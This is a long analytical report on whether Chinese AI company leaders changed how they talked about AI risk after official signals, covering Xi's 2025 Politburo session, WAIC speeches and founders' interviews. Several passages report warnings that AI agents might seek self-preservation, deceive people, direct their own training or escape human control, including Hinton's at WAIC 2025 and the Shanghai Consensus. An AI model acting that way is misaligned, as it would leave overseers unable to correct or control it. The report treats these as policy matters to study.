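The Politburo may have discussed more than the summary shows. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk writes that a study session can take over three months to prepare, with up to three dress rehearsals, and that the Party picks lecturers who will say what the leader expects. The contributor thinks top leaders were listening to safety-minded experts, and as evidence compares Xi's use of "early warning" with a document CnAISDA handed out in Paris that February, which proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The resemblance is suggestive, but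 "early warning" is also a common term in Chinese emergency planning.

At WAIC that July, Zheng said that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. His remarks make it more likely that he raised loss of control with the Politburo in April, but he may have become concerned later, or left it out of a carefully rehearsed lecture.

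Singer's argument about the phrase "global public good" looks weak. He wrote that Xi had borrowed it from a 2024 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists who were worried about AI. The ChinaTalk contributor also thinks the scientists may have influenced the wording, but notes that they called AI *safety* a public good. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI, in a passage on helping developing countries. He also said "international" (国际), not "global", as the Chinese text confirms. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that Xi had adopted the scientists' concerns.

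According to MIRI, Xi called for the same three measures again in July 2026 and also called for steps to prevent loss of control. He had not publicly linked the measures to that danger in the 15 months since April 2025.

### The action plan of 26 July

WAIC published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the text on its website. The opening repeats Xi's pairing of unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and his description of AI as an international public good. The rest differs from the April summary in ways that suit foreign readers. It does not mention self-reliance or mastering chips, and instead calls on countries to remove "technology barriers" and build open-source communities across borders.

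Safety is the tenth of 13 points. The plan's measures include:

- assessing risks promptly and building a system for testing AI;
- sharing information about threats and developing emergency responses;
- investing in research to make AI easier to interpret and safer;
- tracing how people use AI services, to prevent misuse.

The plan also proposes safety guidelines for open-source communities, regular safety assessments of the AI systems that public bodies use, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety tests. These proposals are more practical than Xi's remarks in April. But the plan mentions misuse only in general terms, and it presents "controllability" as an aim without describing how people might lose control. It also omits the "technology monitoring" and "early warning" that Xi mentioned.

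The plan also differs from the April speech in the role it gives companies. In April Xi called for an innovation system "led by enterprises", but his paragraph on risk gave companies no task of their own. The July plan encourages AI companies from different countries to talk to each other and cooperate on ethics and safety, and it emphasises industry's role in writing standards. An executive who wanted to discuss AI risk with foreign competitors could cite the plan as support for doing so.

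The plan was a weak invitation, however, since it gave companies no duties and no deadline. Concordia AI doubts that it will have much practical effect, because it was issued under WAIC's name and not directly by the central government, and it does not specify which government body should carry it out.

### Recognising an echo of April

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" had been in use since at least 2018, so a company that promised such AI in May 2025 was not necessarily responding to the April session.

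"Controllable" is an especially poor marker because Xi used it in two senses. In the paragraph on risk, he said AI should be controllable (可控). In the paragraph on chips, he called for hardware and software that are "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控). Webster explains that this means free of problematic dependence on foreign suppliers. A Huawei executive who praised controllable AI might therefore be promoting domestic chips rather than talking about risk.

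The best signs that an executive is echoing Xi are the rare word 前所未遇 ("never met before") and the combination of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. An executive who used either within a few months of the session would probably be repeating Xi, but he might only be declaring his position.

### Alibaba before and after the session

Alibaba gives the clearest comparison, because its staff and leaders discussed AI on several occasions close to the April session.

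| Date | Who | Subject | Kind of risk language |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Company report | Frontier safety, at length | Frontier risk |
| January 2025 | Researchers at its DAMO Academy | How a weaker model can learn to supervise a stronger one | Technical work related to loss of control |
| February 2025 | Eddie Wu | AGI as the company's main objective | None reported |
| 10 April 2025 | Jack Ma | AI should serve people and protect livelihoods | Closest to present harms |
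| 17 April 2025 | Company safety chapter | Fine-tuning, red teaming and content filters | Mostly compliance |
| 24 September 2025 | Eddie Wu | The path to superintelligence | None |
| 7 November 2025 | Eddie Wu | The same path, and the computing power it needs | None reported |

Alibaba's staff had heard about severe AI risk before the April session. AI Safety in China reports that Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, told the company in a presentation on 3 April that AI's existential risk was more critical than its risks to national and military security. The talk shows that people could discuss the subject at one of China's largest technology companies before Xi's warning, although Lu was an outside speaker and his remarks are not evidence of what Alibaba's leaders thought.

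A week later, Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma made a rare appearance before employees at the company's headquarters in Hangzhou. Luz Ding (2025) reports in *Alibaba’s Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans* that he said technologists were responsible for making sure that AI understands and supports people. He wanted machines to understand humans and do things that humans cannot, rather than become more like humans. Ma's concern for livelihoods suggests that he was thinking about jobs, though the reported remarks do not describe a specific danger. He spoke 15 days before the session at which Xi called for "beneficial, safe, and fair" AI, so he was not echoing that call.

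Wu's most ambitious speech came five months after it, at Alibaba's annual cloud conference on 24 September. He said AGI now seemed inevitable and would be only a beginning. After it would come artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses people and keeps improving itself. According to the transcript that Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, published with her commentary, Wu expected AI to get there in three stages:

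1. AI learns from humans, by training on the text that people have put online.
2. AI assists humans. It breaks down complex goals, writes software and operates digital tools and physical devices.
3. AI surpasses humans. It takes in raw data directly from the physical world, retrains itself and improves its own design, until millions of small adjustments add up to an early form of superintelligence.

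Wu said AGI could free people from up to 80 percent of their routine tasks, and that superintelligence could cure diseases and make interstellar travel possible. The transcript contains nothing about danger, safety or human control, and neither of the two markers from April. Zheng had warned two months earlier about an AI that directs its own training, which closely resembles Wu's third stage. Nine days before the speech, TC260 had released version 2.0 of its framework, which includes the principle that people must keep the final decision at critical stages.

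### Why Wu left out the danger

Politics could explain the omission. Afra writes that after the authorities punished Alibaba for Ma's 2020 speech, large technology companies stopped presenting grand visions and talked about compliance and stability. In 2021 the founder of the delivery company Meituan drew official scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that people read as criticism of the state. Founders learned to say little, and Wu was known for speaking rarely. Afra dates the change in mood to DeepSeek's success, and calls Wu's speech the first time a major Chinese technology company seriously promoted superintelligence.

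If she is right, leaders of large companies had more freedom to speak in 2025, and Wu used it to make a bold forecast. He also went beyond the official position, since the April summary stresses applications and avoids even the term AGI. Because he was willing to do that, he was presumably not waiting for the Party to provide language for discussing the risks. Even so, a bold forecast is politically safer than a warning while the government is urging every industry to adopt AI, so the speech does not show that Wu would have felt free to be pessimistic.

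The commercial explanation is simpler, because Wu's path to superintelligence requires enormous computing power, which Alibaba sells. In the same speech he described plans to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, and the company's share price rose. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing the transcript, found Wu sincere but thought investors' enthusiasm for AI explained more of the new tone than belief did. Matt Sheehan said in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". According to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), the company also wanted to become "the Android of the LLM era", meaning the platform on which other companies build their AI products.

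Wu returned to the three stages and promoted a "super AI cloud" at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost. At the same government-organised event that day, DeepSeek's Chen Deli warned that AI could take most people's jobs. Both men expected AI to do most of the work that people do now. Chen was able to give his warning there, which makes it harder to attribute Wu's optimism to political caution alone, although a chief executive of a listed company has more to lose than a researcher.

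### The other established firms

What Wu of Alibaba said is weak evidence about Robin Li of Baidu, Pony Ma of Tencent, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek or Xu Li of SenseTime. Their companies had all signed the joint safety commitments in December 2024, a month before Ding spoke at Davos, so any general safety language they used in 2025 could have come from that pledge as easily as from Xi. Tencent had also written about frontier safety more than a year before the April session.

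Zhou Hongyi's company, 360, sells security products, so warnings about AI that attacks computer networks or escapes control would help him find customers, while the same warnings might drive away some of Wu's. A frightening remark from Zhou is therefore weaker evidence of political room to discuss AI risk than a similar remark from the head of a company that sells models. The timing of his remarks could still be informative. Zhou has had a reason to talk about threats throughout the period, so if he had begun to describe loss of control only after April 2025, his business interest alone would not explain the change. A new 360 product or a widely reported AI incident might explain it, and one would have to rule those out before attributing the change to Xi.

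## What have company leaders said about risk at the World AI Conference?

Wu described his path to superintelligence at his own company's event. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, by contrast, company leaders are guests of the ministries that govern their industry, and the premier has spoken there about AI's risks since 2024. If official signals made founders more willing to talk about danger, we would expect some of them to have done so at WAIC.

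### Who runs the conference

Several national ministries and the Shanghai government founded WAIC in 2018, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) lists the NDRC, the industry and science ministries and the CAC among the 2023 hosts. The CAC published the final Interim Measures a week after that year's conference opened, so executives spoke as guests of a regulator about to issue rules for their products. The foreign ministry became a host in 2024, when WAIC gained a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024).

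The city's press briefings do not explain how the hosts choose the main speakers. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) mentions that senior officials personally oversaw the planning that year, and they presumably approved anyone who would share a programme with the premier. Local pride may also influence the choice. The same briefing names four leading developers of AI models in the city: Shanghai AI Lab, MiniMax, StepFun and SenseTime. SenseTime's founder gave a keynote at the opening in 2023, and MiniMax's founder gave one in 2025.

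A leader's political exposure depends on which part of the conference he speaks at:

| Part of WAIC | Main audience | What a company leader could lose by speaking bluntly |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ceremony and main forum | Senior officials, foreign delegations, the press | The goodwill of the hosts, in front of the country's leaders |
| Plenary sessions | Officials, scientists, think tanks | Some goodwill, with fewer people watching |
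| Safety forums | Researchers and policy specialists | Little, since danger is the expected subject |
| Exhibition and company events | Customers and investors | Mainly sales |

The last column is a judgement based on the audiences, because nobody has measured the exposure. Concordia AI describes the main forum as effectively an extension of the opening ceremony. It counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when there were more than a hundred smaller forums in total. The commercial side is much larger. Companies reached agreements worth over 40 billion yuan at WAIC 2024, according to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), and over 800 companies took part in the 2025 exhibition.

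### 2023: a warning from Musk

Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, was the senior official at the opening on 6 July 2023. He talked about using AI in every industry and promised to promote its "healthy development". The conference's safety documents were modest. The organisers announced research on the ethics and risks of large models, and an initiative on generative AI.

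*WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (China Daily, 2023) reported that Tesla's Elon Musk, speaking by video, said AI could present risks to society and needed regulation. Executives from Huawei, Microsoft, SenseTime and Tesla spoke at the opening session about how AI boosts economies and changes daily life, according to *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2023). SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, presented his team's research, including a prize-winning computer vision paper and a 3D model of a city (The Tech Outlook, 2023). Companies exhibited ChatGPT-like products for logistics, education, finance and construction, according to the South China Morning Post.

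*New report on the state of AI safety in China* notes that frontier risk was too unusual a subject for a dedicated discussion at WAIC around 2020 but had become a common topic of debate by 2023. On 26 May 2023, six weeks before that year's WAIC, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large official event in Beijing, and cautioned against losing control of advanced AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023).

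### 2024: the Shanghai Declaration

Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on 4 July 2024, the first official of his rank to attend. According to the government's Belt and Road Portal, he said AI was creating new challenges for law, security, employment and ethics. Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety at a roundtable, and a smaller forum issued 30 rules on humanoid robots.

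The main document was the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance*, which Chen Jining announced at the opening. Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has five parts, with development first and safety second. The safety part begins with data security and privacy. It then calls for:

- AI that people can review, monitor and trace, with human decision-making and supervision as the basis;
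- a system for testing AI according to its level of risk;
- action against hacking, malware, disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion;
- measures to keep terrorists and organised criminals from using AI.

The terrorism clause comes close to addressing severe misuse, but the declaration does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or AI that escapes human control. In Yicai Global's *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (2024), Lu Chuanying, the scholar who later told Alibaba about existential risk, pointed out that the declaration put development before security, which he called rare among AI initiatives.

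The declaration makes it harder to tell which official source may have influenced two later company statements. It describes "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", nine months before Xi told the Politburo about unprecedented risks, so an executive who used the word "unprecedented" in 2025 could have taken it from either source. It also encourages industry to write "self-discipline norms", so the seventeen companies that signed joint commitments in December 2024 could have been responding to the declaration rather than to the Third Plenum, which met later in July 2024.

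Zhang Wang, a vice-president of SenseTime and chairman of its AI ethics committee, made the clearest remark about risk by a Chinese company leader at WAIC 2024. China Daily quotes him without naming the forum. He compared AI governance to a vehicle's steering wheel and brakes, saying it keeps innovation from going the wrong way and should adapt to new technology. He did not say what the wrong way might be. Vice Premier Ding made much the same comparison at Davos six months later, so executives who talked about brakes after that were not necessarily quoting him.

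Speakers were more direct at a frontier AI safety forum that Concordia AI (2024) hosted on 5 July. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who was by then a dean at Tsinghua University, named loss of control, misuse and existential risk from AGI. He proposed clear red lines and wanted 10 percent of AI research and development to go to safety. Ji Weidong, a law professor, supported one third. Elsewhere at the conference, Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, said that safety received only 1 percent of investment at the time.

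These proposals would have cost companies money, but the speakers Concordia AI lists include no serving executive of a Chinese company who could have responded. They do include the head of global policy at Hugging Face, an American company, and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of mostly American AI developers. Concordia AI may not have invited Chinese executives, or they may have declined. Official disapproval is a less likely reason, because a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government gave the opening remarks.

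### 26 July 2025: Hinton, then Yan

Li Qiang opened the conference again in 2025. He said AI's risks had drawn widespread attention and that society needed more agreement on how to balance development and security, as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported. According to Concordia AI, he also said AI should always remain under human control. WAIC published the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day.

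Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, was apparently visiting China for the first time. He argued that AI agents could come to want to preserve themselves and gain control, and that nobody yet knew how to train them to be benevolent, according to NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), a post by a Chinese data-industry outlet. He compared the situation to keeping "a very cute tiger cub as a pet", where the owner has to be sure of training it not to kill him when it grows up. The Shanghai Municipal Government published the comparison on its own website in *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025).

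According to the NetEase post, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie spoke next, giving a talk called "Everyone's AI". The English transcript that MiniMax (2025) published does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Much of it is about cheaper and more useful products. Yan said people had made over 300 million videos in six months with Hailuo, MiniMax's video generator. He also showed how AI could redraw Haibao, the mascot of Shanghai's 2010 World Expo.

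Some remarks touched on matters that worry safety researchers. Yan said AI supported or generated over 70 percent of MiniMax's code and 90 percent of its data analysis, and that better models "help us build even better models in return". He presented this as a gain in efficiency. In the same main forum, Zheng Nanning warned about AI that directs its own training, and added that rushing to deploy AI would probably weaken human oversight. Yan was describing tools for engineers, which fall well short of what Zheng feared, but both men were describing a trend toward using AI to build AI.

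Yan also used the word "alignment", but to mean that companies train their models for different goals, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or creativity, rather than Hinton's problem of making AI benevolent. He gave these different goals as one reason why no single company would monopolise AI. His other reasons were systems that combine several models and the progress of open-source AI.

Monopoly was the only danger Yan discussed at any length, and he expected the world to avoid it. He said AGI "must serve the many, not the few". That morning, Li Qiang had warned that technological monopolies would restrict AI to a few countries and companies. *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, shared the concern. Yan's message suited the occasion, but he may not have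 tailored it to the event, since "Intelligence with Everyone" was already MiniMax's slogan and a company with large rivals has its own reasons to oppose monopoly.

Yan may still worry about uncontrollable AI. The organisers may have asked him to talk about industry, and a short keynote leaves out most of what a speaker thinks. MiniMax had signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments. Three weeks before the keynote, the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) had listed the company as an observer.

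The NetEase post also summarises remarks by two other company leaders at the conference. Wang Xingxing of Unitree said he let AI write much of his code and called for cooperation between China and the United States. Yang Jie, chairman of state-owned China Mobile, looked forward to a "symbiosis" of people and machines and said his company would pursue AGI. The summaries include no warning from either leader.

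### The state-backed speakers

The strongest warning about misuse from an official body came later that day, at a three-hour plenary session on development and safety organised by CnAISDA. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, said advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Executives had reason to listen because CAICT had organised their safety commitments, though the revised commitments released at the same session were much vaguer.

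The Carnegie Endowment had written in June that WAIC would give an early indication of how seriously China's top leaders would engage with CnAISDA. The officials who came to the session were an executive vice mayor of Shanghai and Huo Fupeng, the director of a centre under the NDRC. Huo said that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before. This showed real government backing, but from officials who rank well below the premier.

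Zhou Bowen spoke at the other plenary session, on scientific frontiers. In 2024 he had proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve at the same rate as capability. In 2025 he presented a five-level scale of AGI, with safety standards that rise with ability, and a set of safety projects called SafeWork, which included the framework of red and yellow lines that his laboratory had written with Concordia AI. Researchers had already used the framework to test 18 leading models. Zhou had safety work to announce because his laboratory does safety research, while Yan was announcing a video generator.

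### Did company leaders' language change?

In the recorded remarks, company leaders did not move towards talking about severe misuse or loss of control. Tang talked about research in 2023, Zhang talked about governance in general terms in 2024, and Yan talked about monopoly in 2025, which does not fit any of the four kinds of risk language. Most of the period's official signals came out between the first and last of these speeches.

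This sample is small, and the speakers were different people with different jobs. More than 50 senior executives were due to attend in 2023 alone, and reporters could have missed an alarming remark made away from the main stage. Still, if the signals had a strong effect, it should have shown up in remarks made on or near the main stage.

Between 2024 and 2025, institutions close to the state became more specific about risk, but company leaders on the same programme did not. In the official part of the programme, the three main forums in 2024 were on global governance, industry and science, and in 2025 a plenary session was explicitly about safety for the first time. By 2025 the head of a ministry think tank was also naming weapons that the 2024 declaration had left out.

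One founder went further than company leaders did on stage. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement from a meeting of Chinese and foreign experts in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. The Shanghai Consensus warns that future AI systems may deceive people and "escape our control", and calls for red lines that outsiders could verify. Hinton, Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, also signed. Signing is easier in such respected company, but Zhu still put his name to a warning about loss of control the day before Yan gave his keynote.

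### Did the stage select its speakers?

The hosts allowed discussion of dangerous AI on the main stage, where they gave Hinton and Zheng prominent places. They may have wanted scientists and think tanks to discuss danger and founders to show what Chinese companies can build. A founder chosen for that purpose would have had little reason to talk about extinction, even if nobody had told him to avoid it.

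Baidu's Robin Li and the heads of Baichuan and Moonshot AI were blunter at conferences in Beijing, each within a few weeks of that year's WAIC. This may be because WAIC selects for uncontroversial speakers, but it could also reflect where the companies are based. Baidu, Baichuan and Moonshot are all Beijing companies, and a Shanghai government that wants to promote its own industry would tend to pick SenseTime and MiniMax whatever their founders thought about risk.

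Comparing the same person in two settings avoids that problem. The Belt and Road Portal quoted Zhou Bowen listing data leaks, privacy, copyright, disinformation and bias as risks in a keynote at WAIC 2024. At the safety forum on 5 July, he warned of malicious use and loss of control. The portal may have chosen his milder examples, but if the quotation is representative, even the head of a state-backed laboratory changed which dangers he named to suit his audience. The setting seems to have mattered less for Wang Xingxing. In his reported remarks, he mentioned no severe risk at WAIC or, four months later, in Wuzhen, where he shared the stage with Chen Deli.

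## What have the founders of Chinese AGI start-ups said about the risks of AGI?

Several of the start-ups that build China's large models say their goal is AGI, so interviewers sometimes ask their founders what it might do to people. Founders can explain their views in more detail in a long interview or at a technical meeting than in a WAIC keynote. The founders' most serious known remarks date from March and June 2024, before the Third Plenum and Xi's warning to the Politburo.

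### What founders mean by AGI

Many of the founders describe AGI as a system that can do people's work. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that AI would have achieved an "occupation" (工种, a trade or type of job) once it could complete long tasks inside phones and computers. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the same event that AGI was really about solving the rare problems that users can't get help with anywhere else.

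*Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* translates two interviews published in February 2024. Yang thought an AGI company might charge by the task, like an outsourcing firm. He expected "some degree of AGI" within three years that could do many of the things people do today, perhaps better. He also wanted AI that keeps improving without data from people, and hoped to reach this in two to three years. He compared existing AI to a box with a power cord and a data cord, and said the next generation had to work with the data cord unplugged.

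The main concern with a machine worker is unemployment, but people might also lose control of AI that improves itself. Yang's milestone is close to the self-directed training that Zheng Nanning warned about in 2025, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng expected something similar. Founders who took their own plans seriously therefore had reason to discuss loss of control as well as jobs.

### Yang Zhilin's answers in 2024

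The longer of Yang's interviews appeared on Tencent News on 29 February 2024. Near the end, the interviewer asked him three questions that invited him to name a danger:

- What did he make of Geoffrey Hinton's repeated calls for AI safety? Yang said they showed that Hinton had great confidence in how far the technology would go. He did not say whether Hinton was right to worry.
- What would he do to protect humanity if he ran the leading AGI company? He said it was too early to think about this, but that Moonshot was willing to work with others in society, including on "more safety measures in our models".
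- What would he least like to see if AGI kept developing? He named nothing, said he was "rather optimistic", and expected AGI to help human civilisation reach its next stage.

"More safety measures" is too vague to fit any of the four kinds of risk language. These answers are better evidence of Yang's public position than a keynote without the word "risk" would be, because he had to choose what to leave out. However, Moonshot was raising over a billion dollars at the time, so Yang, like Liang in 2026, had investors to reassure.

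In the other interview, with the technology outlet Overseas Unicorn, Yang said he expected AGI to raise productivity and change culture and values. He said fewer people might work for money, and people might spend more time in "the spiritual world". DeepSeek's Chen Deli later described much the same future as a reason for companies to become guardians of humanity.

Yang did talk about alignment, but mainly in relation to accuracy. He said alignment could help cure hallucination if developers found the right data. He also thought a model that almost never got its facts wrong would not need to explain itself. Many safety researchers, however, want explanations so they can find out whether a model is pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

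At the June 2024 conference in Beijing, Yang raised that possibility himself when he spoke of a model with its own intentions. He may have changed his mind since February, or he may have spoken differently because of the setting. In November, when Moonshot presented a new mathematics model to the press, he was optimistic again. He said AGI was still at an early stage and that achieving it would be a great outcome, whoever did it.

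### Zhipu's chief executive signs a warning

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed a statement warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) reported. Hinton also signed it. The statement came from the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, where Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines in AI development. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

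AI Safety in China found Zhang's signature notable because he had not previously expressed major concern about frontier risk. The same was true of Li Hang of ByteDance, who also signed. Zhang signed as an individual, so his signature is better evidence of his own views than a company's name on an industry pledge would be. But he did not write the text alone, and the text did not commit Zhipu to any concrete safety measure.

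Two official signals could have made it easier for Zhang to sign. Concordia AI notes that Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line. TC260 then issued its technical document with the clause on deception and self-replication on 29 February, ten days before the meeting. The clause is an unlikely cause, because the organisers must have planned an international meeting earlier than that. Li's remark is a more likely one, since it came earlier, from a much more senior source, and used the same phrase. But "red line" is a common expression in Chinese politics and arms control, and the scientists were also drawing on the Cold War as a model of cooperation.

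On 9 May 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, held an invited talk on Zhipu's ChatGLM model. According to the abstract on ICLR's website, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, the talk would cover "the opportunities, challenges, and risks of AGI". The abstract does not specify the risks.

### Wang Xiaochuan and the other founders

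Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan made the bluntest remark when he compared AGI to nuclear bombs at the same June conference. Chan (2026), an American specialist on Chinese technology, writes in the opinion article *China is scared of AI* that founders of Chinese AI companies do not give warnings like Sam Altman's in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This seems right as a generalisation, but Wang came close to such a warning and Zhang Peng signed one.

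It is harder to tell what Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Jiang Daxin of StepFun and Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI think about the risks of AGI. MiniMax and 01.AI signed pledges, and Yan gave an upbeat keynote at WAIC in 2025, but these are not enough to show what the founders think. Their interviews and books would be much better evidence.

### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. Tang, Yang and Lin gave talks, and Tang and Lin then joined a panel with Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), the stated aim was to explore new approaches to AGI and the main challenges in developing it. The speakers knew the technology and had hours to discuss it, so the summit should be a good place to look for discussion of AGI's risks.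 By then, TC260 had published two versions of its framework and Xi had told the Politburo about unprecedented risks.

By a rough count, about 350 of the roughly 10,000 words in ChinaTalk's English version deal with fear of AI, alignment or governance. Nearly all of them come from the closing speech by Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua professor who said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI.

Zhang Bo described three levels at which AI could become a "subject", meaning something with a standing of its own:

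1. It can act and carry out tasks. AI has already reached this level, and people welcome it.
2. It can bear responsibility for what it does. Researchers want this but find it very difficult.
3. It can have experiences and be conscious. Zhang said this was what people feared most.

He said more about the fear of AI than any other speaker, but he told people who run companies that they "may not need to think that far ahead" and could concentrate on the first two levels, which would leave the most frightening part to others. He said they did have to consider alignment and governance. But he doubted that machines should simply align with humans, who can be greedy and deceptive, and he thought governing researchers and users was more important than governing machines.

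Tang had discussed the same prospect that day with interest and no apparent fear. He was inclined to think that models could become self-aware, called this worth exploring, and said AI might one day be conscious. He wanted machines to be able to explain why they had produced something and what their goals were. This ability would be very useful for keeping AI under control, but Tang presented it as a step towards machines that think like people.

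Of the founders at the summit, Yang came closest to discussing danger. He quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, about why people should keep developing AGI. According to that conversation, giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and fear must not stop progress. In quoting this, Yang acknowledged that some people are afraid, but ChinaTalk's short summary of his talk does not mention what they are afraid of.

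Yao and Lin are employees, not founders, though they speak for large companies. Yao said AI was already learning by itself in limited ways, citing Anthropic's Claude, which he said had written 95 percent of the code for its own project. He saw this change as gradual. His comments on jobs were mild and concerned present harms. He said that people who know how to use AI were replacing people who do not, and he recommended better education.

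The panellists mostly used "risk" to mean betting on unproven research. Yao complained that Chinese researchers prefer "safer problems", meaning ones that somebody has already shown how to solve. Lin praised Americans' appetite for risk, citing the wealthy people who kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. A search of the transcript for "risk" and "safe" would therefore return many calls for boldness that could be mistaken for concern about AI.

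The speakers' silence on safety is weak evidence of their views. The moderator asked about companies' strategies, the next technical approach, agents, and China's chances of leading the field within five years, but not about safety. Zhipu had also just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Tang had new shareholders to consider.

ChinaTalk also cut the Chinese transcript to half its length for its English translation. In the English version, the moderator refers to remarks by Lin about AI taking the initiative, but the remarks themselves do not appear. Lin could have expressed worries about control in them. An AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) lists "enhanced safety alignment" among the experts' predictions for future models. The summary could be wrong, but it is another reason to suspect that company speakers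 said more about safety than ChinaTalk's version includes.

### The remarks beside the official signals

| Date | Speaker and setting | Remark | Kind of risk language | A recent official signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Yang, Chinese interview | Willing to add safety measures; optimistic about AGI | None specific | Li Qiang at Davos, January 2024 |
| March 2024 | Zhang Peng, statement with foreign scientists | AI could pose existential risks | Loss of control or extinction | TC260's technical document, February 2024 |
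| June 2024 | Wang, Beijing conference | AGI could cause extinction, like nuclear bombs | Loss of control or extinction | Draft national standard, May 2024, which left out long-term risks |
| June 2024 | Yang, same conference | A model might have its own intentions | Loss of control | Same draft standard |
| November 2024 | Yang, meeting with Chinese media | AGI would be a great outcome, whoever achieves it | None | Version 1.0 of TC260's framework, September 2024 |
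| January 2026 | Tang, AGI-Next | Machine self-awareness is worth exploring | None | Version 2.0 of the framework, September 2025 |
| January 2026 | Yang, AGI-Next | Fear must not stop progress | None specific | Same version |

All the grave remarks came before July 2024, the opposite of what one would expect if the major signals had freed founders to speak. By January 2026, founders could have cited the plenum, the framework and Xi, but the two who spoke at AGI-Next sounded more relaxed. Yang is the only founder in the table with remarks from several dates, and he did not become more cautious over time. But seven remarks by four people are a small sample, and one long interview with Wang from 2025 could change this pattern.

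The claim is stronger if we count what officials said abroad. Zhang Jun's "stop button" remark at the United Nations in July 2023, collected by MIRI, and Li Qiang's mention of a red line at Davos both came before the founders' grave remarks. Founders may only have needed to know that the subject was respectable. However, in August 2024 Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community as a whole discussed safety. Founders who spoke up that spring may have joined a discussion that scientists had started.

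Apart from "red lines", the founders used hardly any official wording when they talked about danger. In the remarks in the table, no founder used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" or called the risks unprecedented. This suggests that they were not just declaring support for the official position, as a provincial Party secretary might.

Official language is easier to find in talk about national achievement. In February 2024 Yang said he did not want to build "China's" version of anything, because true AGI would be global. On 25 March 2026 he gave a keynote at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, the official event where Baidu's Robin Li cautioned in 2023 against losing control of AI. According to *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟* (Li, 2026), Yang talked about turning energy into intelligence more efficiently and challenging technical standards that are ten years old. The headline calls this a "Chinese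 solution" (中国方案), a stock phrase in official writing, for the age of intelligence, though the phrase may well be the reporter's and not Yang's.

### Foreign and domestic audiences

Zhang Peng signed his warning alongside famous foreign scientists, and the ICLR abstract that mentions the risks of AGI was written for an international audience. At AGI-Next, before a mostly Chinese audience, Tang treated conscious machines as an interesting research question. This suggests that founders talk about danger when they have a foreign audience. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments two months after the Beijing statement, had some reason to do so.

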